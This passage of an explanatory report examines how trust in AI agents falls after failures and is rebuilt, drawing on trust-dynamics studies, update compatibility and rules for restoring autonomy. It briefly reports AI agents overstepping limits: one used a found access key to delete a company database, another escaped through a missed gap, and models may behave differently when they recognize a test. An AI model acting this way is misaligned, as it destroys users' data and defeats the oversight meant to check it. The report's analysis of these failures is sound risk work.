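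The company should choose the payments for such a trial at random from the kind it has stopped delegating, including those to new accounts. It should also cap the amount the agent can send. If staff choose the payments, they will probably pick ones that look easy, and even after a year of successes the company would have learned nothing about the dangerous ones.

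## How past failures shape trust in more capable systems

A company that runs a careful trial learns about the agent it tested, but the developer may have released a more capable one by the time the trial ends. The company then has to decide how far to trust a system it has hardly used. Many people will at first judge the new system by what they remember of the old one, including its worst failure.

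### How trust falls and recovers

A simple model treats trust as the share of tasks a person expects a system to complete successfully. The person keeps two running totals, *a* for successes and *b* for failures, and their trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds a weight *w* to *b*. When *w* is 1, a failure counts as much as a success, and when *w* is 10, it counts ten times as much. This is called a beta model, after the probability distribution that represents the person's uncertainty about the success rate.

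Two managers each start with *a* = 49 and *b* = 1, and then see the system fail once.

| | Manager who counts (*w* = 1) | Manager who overweights failures (*w* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the failure | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Trust after the failure | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.98 | 49 | 490 |

The second manager's trust will probably never return to 0.98. A system with a true success rate of 0.98 fails about once in 50 tasks, so it will almost certainly fail again long before it completes 490 in a row. If the system succeeds at a rate *r*, trust eventually settles around *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)*w*), which for this manager is 0.83. The system would have to fail only about once in 491 tasks to keep this manager's trust at 0.98.

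The same bias can lead a company to drop an agent it should keep. The invoice agent from earlier sections fails once in 10,000 payments, and the company can accept one failure in 4,000. A manager with *w* = 10 would believe the agent fails about once in 1,000 payments and withdraw it.

### Whether failures really weigh more

The model comes from Guo and Yang (2020), *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, which gave successes and failures separate weights and estimated both for each person. It used data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The drones' warnings were right 70 to 90 percent of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

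For most participants, a failure affected trust more than a success did. The model predicted their trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. But it fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang describe "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. If the executive who decides on an AI agent is a disbeliever, a longer record of success won't raise their trust much.

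Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how an automated aid's single successes and failures changed people's trust in it. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures, then tried 40 times to say which of two pictures they had seen before, with advice from the aid each time. On a scale from 0 to 100, wrong advice lowered trust by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points, depending on the circumstances, and correct advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

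That difference is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems. Someone who only counts successes and failures, and whose trust is 0.75, also loses three times as much trust from a failure as they gain from a success, because they already expected the success. Participants' final trust is more informative. It averaged 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. If trust had settled by then, and if the scale works like a probability, these figures imply a *w* of about 1.4 to 2.0. People seem to give failures more weight than successes, but in this experiment far less than ten times as much.

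A single dramatic failure could affect trust more than these routine ones. Yang and colleagues found that when an aid gave wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if people followed it and got the answer wrong, but by 3.7 if they ignored it and got the answer right, although the aid had made the same mistake. This could be one reason people learn too little from near misses.

Correct advice also earned more trust when the person's own first answer had been wrong (1.9 points versus 1.2). An organization that restricts an AI to tasks its staff find easy may therefore rebuild trust slowly, even if the AI makes no mistakes.

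How often failures happen matters as well as how much each one affects trust. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), each failure had 1.5 times the effect of a success. When robots succeeded 90 percent of the time, simulated people lost only 13 percent as much trust as they gained over the whole run. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions, so it isn't evidence of how real people weigh failures.

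### Apologies and promises

Organizations often try to restore trust faster by explaining or apologizing. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's trust in a robot fell by 19.5 points after it failed to deliver materials. When the robot apologized and showed a sad face, they regained 44 percent of the lost trust. After a failure in a second task, the same response restored 38 percent. The literature review in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) similarly reports that apologies, explanations and promises work less well as failures accumulate.

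An apology can be evidence if it shows that the system noticed its mistake, although the beta model gives it no weight because it is neither a success nor a failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed on purpose. They rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures than when it ignored them. In some sessions the robot also corrected its mistakes, which is a better reason to trust it than an acknowledgment alone.

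After an incident, an organization should give much more weight to a cancelled access key than to anything the AI agent writes about itself. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also wrote a confession, but the confession didn't make another deletion any less likely.

Promising to do better is riskier still. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that made this promise and then failed again lost more trust than when it had said nothing. A company that tells customers an incident can't happen again takes the same risk, especially if it hasn't found the cause.

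Tabatabaei and colleagues also found that three different failures lowered people's opinion of the robot more than the same failure occurring three times. That is partly reasonable, since varied failures suggest that other kinds will follow. But a failure that returns after a repair, as Waymo's did, should not reassure people just because it is familiar.

### How much of the old record still applies

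Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability never changes. This is reasonable for an hour-long session with simulated drones, but an AI developer may replace a model several times in a year. The company using it then has to decide how much of *a* and *b* to carry over.

One mistake is to count all of an old agent's failures against the new version, which can lead a company to distrust it for a fault that has been fixed. Suppose the old agent failed on 20 of 1,000 tasks, and the developer then removed the fault behind 18 of those failures. If the new version fails on 2 of its first 1,000 tasks, combining the two records gives 22 failures in 2,000 tasks, or 1.1 percent, more than five times the new version's own rate of 0.2 percent.

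The opposite mistake is to discard the earlier version's record. If the developer has not removed the fault, the new version still fails on about 2 percent of tasks, but it has a 36 percent chance of completing its first 50 without a failure. A company that counts only the new version's tasks could take such a run as proof that the fault is gone.

Discounting the whole old record avoids the worst of both mistakes, but it treats all 20 failures alike, even though the company may know that the developer fixed some and not others. Sorting failures by cause takes more work but gives a much better answer.

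| Cause of the old failure | What a new model changes | How much of the old record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own setup, such as an access key in an ordinary file | Nothing | All of it, until someone fixes the setup |
| A weakness that the developer says it has trained away | Possibly a lot | Most of it until tests confirm the repair, then little |
| A habit of working around obstacles | The model may do it less often but more skilfully | All of it, as a warning about what could happen |

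The last kind of failure can get worse as models improve. A weaker agent than the one at PocketOS might have given up before it found the key, and a stronger one might find a better-hidden key. Training can reduce such behaviour without removing it. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its 2026 incidents, two newer models still took severely harmful actions, though less than half as often as Claude Mythos 5. It would have been wrong to apply the earlier model's whole record to the newer ones, or to discard it.

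A lower failure rate may not make a new system safer to use, because companies tend to give more capable systems more important work. If the new invoice agent fails once in 20,000 payments, half as often as before, but handles payments ten times as large, a failure costs $200,000 instead of $20,000. The expected loss rises from $2 to $10 per payment. Although the new agent deserves more trust than the old one, it should not handle the larger payments unless the benefit per payment has risen above $10.

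### Updates that break what users have learned

People who work with an AI system learn when to rely on it, and an update can make this knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it fits users' experience with the earlier version. They found that ordinary machine learning methods did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes classification tasks.

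A more accurate system can therefore lead to worse results. Suppose the old invoice agent makes 20 errors in 200,000 payments, all on new accounts. Clerks know this, so they call the supplier before each payment to a new account and prevent half the errors, leaving 10. An update cuts the errors to 12, but all are on familiar accounts, where nobody calls. The company then loses 20 percent more money even though the agent makes 40 percent fewer errors.

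Bansal and colleagues propose a training method that penalizes new errors more heavily than old ones. Developers can set the strength of the penalty, giving up some accuracy for compatibility. The alternative is to retrain the users, but *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) says this is often impractical because updates may come too often, they can change a system's behaviour in many unrelated ways, and developers often can't summarize those changes in a form people understand.

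Besides the total number of errors, a company deciding whether to lift a limit after an update needs to know which errors are new and whether its existing checks would catch them.

### Slow learning and beliefs that carry over

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people adjust when an AI's reliability changes from one task to the next. Their 240 participants did ten rounds of each of three tasks with a simulated AI assistant. The researchers scripted it to be right 30 percent of the time at finding grammar errors, 60 percent at planning trips and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

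Participants carried over part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task, and a system that is bad at one task may well be bad at another. But the result suggests that a failure in one kind of work can lower expectations for another.

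Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule required, given their own starting beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people overreact to failure. One possible explanation is that people react weakly to ordinary errors in a series, like those in this experiment, but strongly to a vivid error.

Slow updating doesn't cause lasting distrust by itself. People who give successes and failures half their proper weight still reach the right level of trust, but they need twice as much experience to get there. If the model changes every few months, they may always be judging the previous version.

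People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy also strongly predicted whether they let it answer for them, while people who were more confident in their own ability delegated less. An organization could therefore improve a system considerably and see no change in how staff use it, because staff haven't noticed the improvement.

### Showing that a system has improved

Algorithm aversion seems to depend partly on the belief that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested whether evidence of learning would reduce this aversion. They asked 300 people to choose either a psychologist or an algorithm to evaluate someone's personality, and offered a $1 bonus for choosing the more accurate one. They gave participants no information about the psychologist's record.

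| What participants learned about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% |
| It was right 80% of the time | 50.5% |
| It was right 60% of the time in its first 3 months, 70% in its first 6 months and 80% in its first year | 66.3% |

Evidence of improvement clearly helped, but so did any performance record, even one with a 20 percent error rate. A company that describes only the failure after an incident leaves out the system's record, which is the information most likely to put the failure in proportion.

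Preferring the improving algorithm was also sensible. If the figures are running totals and the workload was steady, its accuracy rose to about 90 percent in the second half of the year. Participants who noticed this were choosing the better forecaster rather than favoring an algorithm because it learns.

In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect when people watched the improvement happen. Participants imagined working at a call centre and forecast the number of calls. They relied on human and algorithmic advisers equally at first, but differently once they were familiar with advisers that made errors. Seeing that an adviser could learn counteracted the effect of that familiarity.

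People can also believe that a system learns without any evidence that it does. In another experiment by Reich and colleagues, 200 people chose whether to judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to a computer program. When the researchers called the program an "algorithm", 43.6 percent left the judgment to it. When they called it a "machine learning algorithm", 66.7 percent did, although the researchers gave no information about its accuracy in either case.

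An AI agent usually doesn't learn from a mistake the way a colleague would, so someone has to change its instructions, its access or the model itself. A company that wants to restore deserved trust should show results from before and after that change on the kind of task the agent got wrong. A rising overall average is less useful because it could come entirely from easier tasks.

### When AI becomes the usual choice

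People may also become more tolerant of AI failures simply because AI is no longer new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college that was testing how it screened applicants. Either a human officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who had gone on to fail. Participants read that one of the two methods was the convention, meaning the college had used it for ten years, most other colleges used it too, and the system depended on it.

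The 594 participants then chose which method the state should use in future. In a second study, 605 people faced the same choice about checking loudspeakers for defects, where the human or the algorithm had missed 12 of 30.

| Study and convention | Would still recommend a human who had erred | Would still recommend an algorithm that had erred |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, humans usual | 55.5% | 10.8% |
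| Admissions, algorithms usual | 18.0% | 19.3% |
| Loudspeakers, humans usual | 48.3% | 6.0% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms usual | 7.2% | 30.7% |

In both studies, people changed how they treated the human more than how they treated the algorithm. When algorithms were the norm, most participants still wanted to replace an algorithm that had erred, but they were also much less willing to keep a human who had erred. They still rated the algorithm's mistakes as somewhat more serious.

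The cases were invented, and the errors were identical in every version of each story. The description of the convention included several advantages at once, so the studies can't show which one mattered. If the pattern holds for AI agents, people will give less weight to a failure as agents become normal. That would reduce over-correction, but it could also lead organizations to tolerate faults they would once have investigated.

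What people permit an agent to do measures their trust more directly than what they say about it. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that trust changes in kind as well as amount. But like Mittal and colleagues' survey, these data leave out people who gave up after a bad failure.

Such data became harder to interpret in 2026, when Anthropic made automatic checking the default. A user who lets the agent work without asking for approval may trust it more than before, or may never have opened the settings. To test whether that summer's incidents reduced trust, researchers would have to study people who deliberately changed a setting.

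### How AI agents trust one another

When several AI agents work together, each must decide how much of the others' work to check. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a game in which four agents must escape from a room. Each has the answer to one of four puzzles, and any agent can offer a password that combines all four answers. A correct password frees everyone, while a wrong one kills the agent that offered it. If no agent offers a password in a round, one agent dies at random.

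In Chen's experiment, an agent could pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle, so an agent that declined to check was relying on the other to be right. In each run, one model played three of the agents, and Chen scripted the fourth to be reliable or to fail in particular games. Chen compared the model's checking with that of a version with no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable teammate | After the teammate failed in the first game |
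|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models learned to check a reliable teammate much less. After a single early failure, most of them regained this trust more slowly than they formed it with a teammate that never failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as much as if it had no history with the teammate.

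The models also differed in how they divided their checks among teammates. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48 percent of its checks at the teammate that had failed, up from 7 percent without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28 percent, up from 3. The two Claude models spread their checks across the team much as before. Chen describes this as suspicion of the whole team, but Sonnet made no more checks in total than it did with a perfect teammate, so it may hardly have reacted. When the teammate failed twice in a row, both Claude models directed more than half of their checks at it.

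Failures close together did more lasting damage to trust than the same number spread out. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at a teammate that had failed in the first two games, but only 24 percent at one that had failed in the first and fifth. The beta model can't explain this difference because it counts failures without regard to their order. Checking more after consecutive failures may be reasonable, since they may share a cause that is still present.

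More checking did not make the agents safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score, and 99 percent of its deaths occurred because nobody volunteered. But Chen designed the game to punish delay. The same caution could be an advantage in work where waiting does little harm but a mistake does serious harm, such as deleting old backups.

The samples were small, with 5 to 10 runs for each condition, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic. The results also apply only to the six versions tested, so a company that updates its agents would have to measure again. It should also check its agents' memory, because if one agent in a team gets a new model, the others may still have notes about the old model's failures or successes. They could then trust the new model too little or too much, as people do.

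### Rules for giving autonomy back

An organization can decide in advance what will end a limit on an AI system's autonomy, so that lifting the limit depends less on how people feel about the last failure. The four main kinds of rule for this each rely on a different assumption.

| The limit ends | What the rule assumes | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On a set date | Someone will have fixed the fault by then | The date arrives before the repair, or long after it |
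| After a certain amount of use without failure | The organization notices failures, and the tasks resemble those it will hand back | Staff hide failures, or the agent does only easy tasks |
| When someone proves that the cause is gone | The diagnosis is right | The same failure happens for another reason |
| In stages, with an automatic step back after a failure | Early failures will be small and quickly noticed | A serious failure appears only at the last stage, or nobody detects it |

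A date uses no evidence, so it works better as a deadline for reviewing the limit than as a reason to lift it.

Requiring a run of failure-free use is less strict than it sounds if the count restarts after each failure. Suppose the company requires the invoice agent to make 12,000 payments in a row without a failure, as the rule of three suggests. An agent that fails once in 10,000 payments, which is well within the limit, has only a 30 percent chance of passing at the first attempt. With restarts, it will pass after about 23 days on average at 1,000 payments a day. But an agent that fails once in 4,000 payments, and so offers no benefit, will also pass eventually, after about 76 days on average. The company should therefore keep earlier failures in the calculation instead of discarding them at each restart.

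A company can show much more quickly that the cause is gone. The old agent failed on about 1 in 200 payments to new accounts. If a repaired version handles 600 such payments without a failure, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate has fallen. Those payments would take a month of normal business, but engineers could run 600 recorded cases in a closed environment much faster. The weakness of this rule is that the diagnosis can be wrong or incomplete, as OpenAI learned when an agent escaped in September 2026 through a gap that the company had missed.

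Expanding an agent's autonomy in stages limits the damage if the diagnosis of an earlier failure was wrong. The agent might handle 10 payments a day, then 100, then 1,000, and drop back one stage whenever it sends money to the wrong account. This works for failures that someone notices within hours. It would not have helped with the false police tip in Philadelphia, which went undetected for two months, and it offers little protection against irreversible actions.

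All the rules that use evidence become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Collecting more results from tests it recognizes doesn't help, because they all have the same flaw.

This problem affects some rules more than others. A rule based on a date ignores the model's behaviour, so neither a misleading test nor a real warning can affect it. A rule based on failure-free use is reasonably safe if the record comes from ordinary work, but much less so if it comes from a closed environment or openly supervised work. A rule based on stages uses real tasks, which helps, but a model might still behave differently when the stakes rise, so good results with small payments are limited evidence about large ones.

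How engineers can confirm that they have fixed the cause of a failure depends on what the cause was. If an agent deleted a database with a key it found in a file, they can cancel the key and check that it no longer works, however the model behaves. If the cause was the model's willingness to use a key it shouldn't have used, they have to observe the model, and tests may mislead because its behaviour can depend on what it believes about its situation. Anthropic's condition for restoring live internet access to its evaluations partly avoids this difficulty, because it concerns the company's monitoring, which engineers can test without knowing what the model believes.

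It would be sensible for the company to first fix what it controls, such as the invoice agent's access and payment caps, and check each fix directly. It could then test the repaired agent on recorded payments to new accounts and let it handle real ones again in stages, each lasting long enough for suppliers to complain about missing money. If suppliers usually take 30 days to notice, a one-week stage will look successful even if the agent is unreliable.
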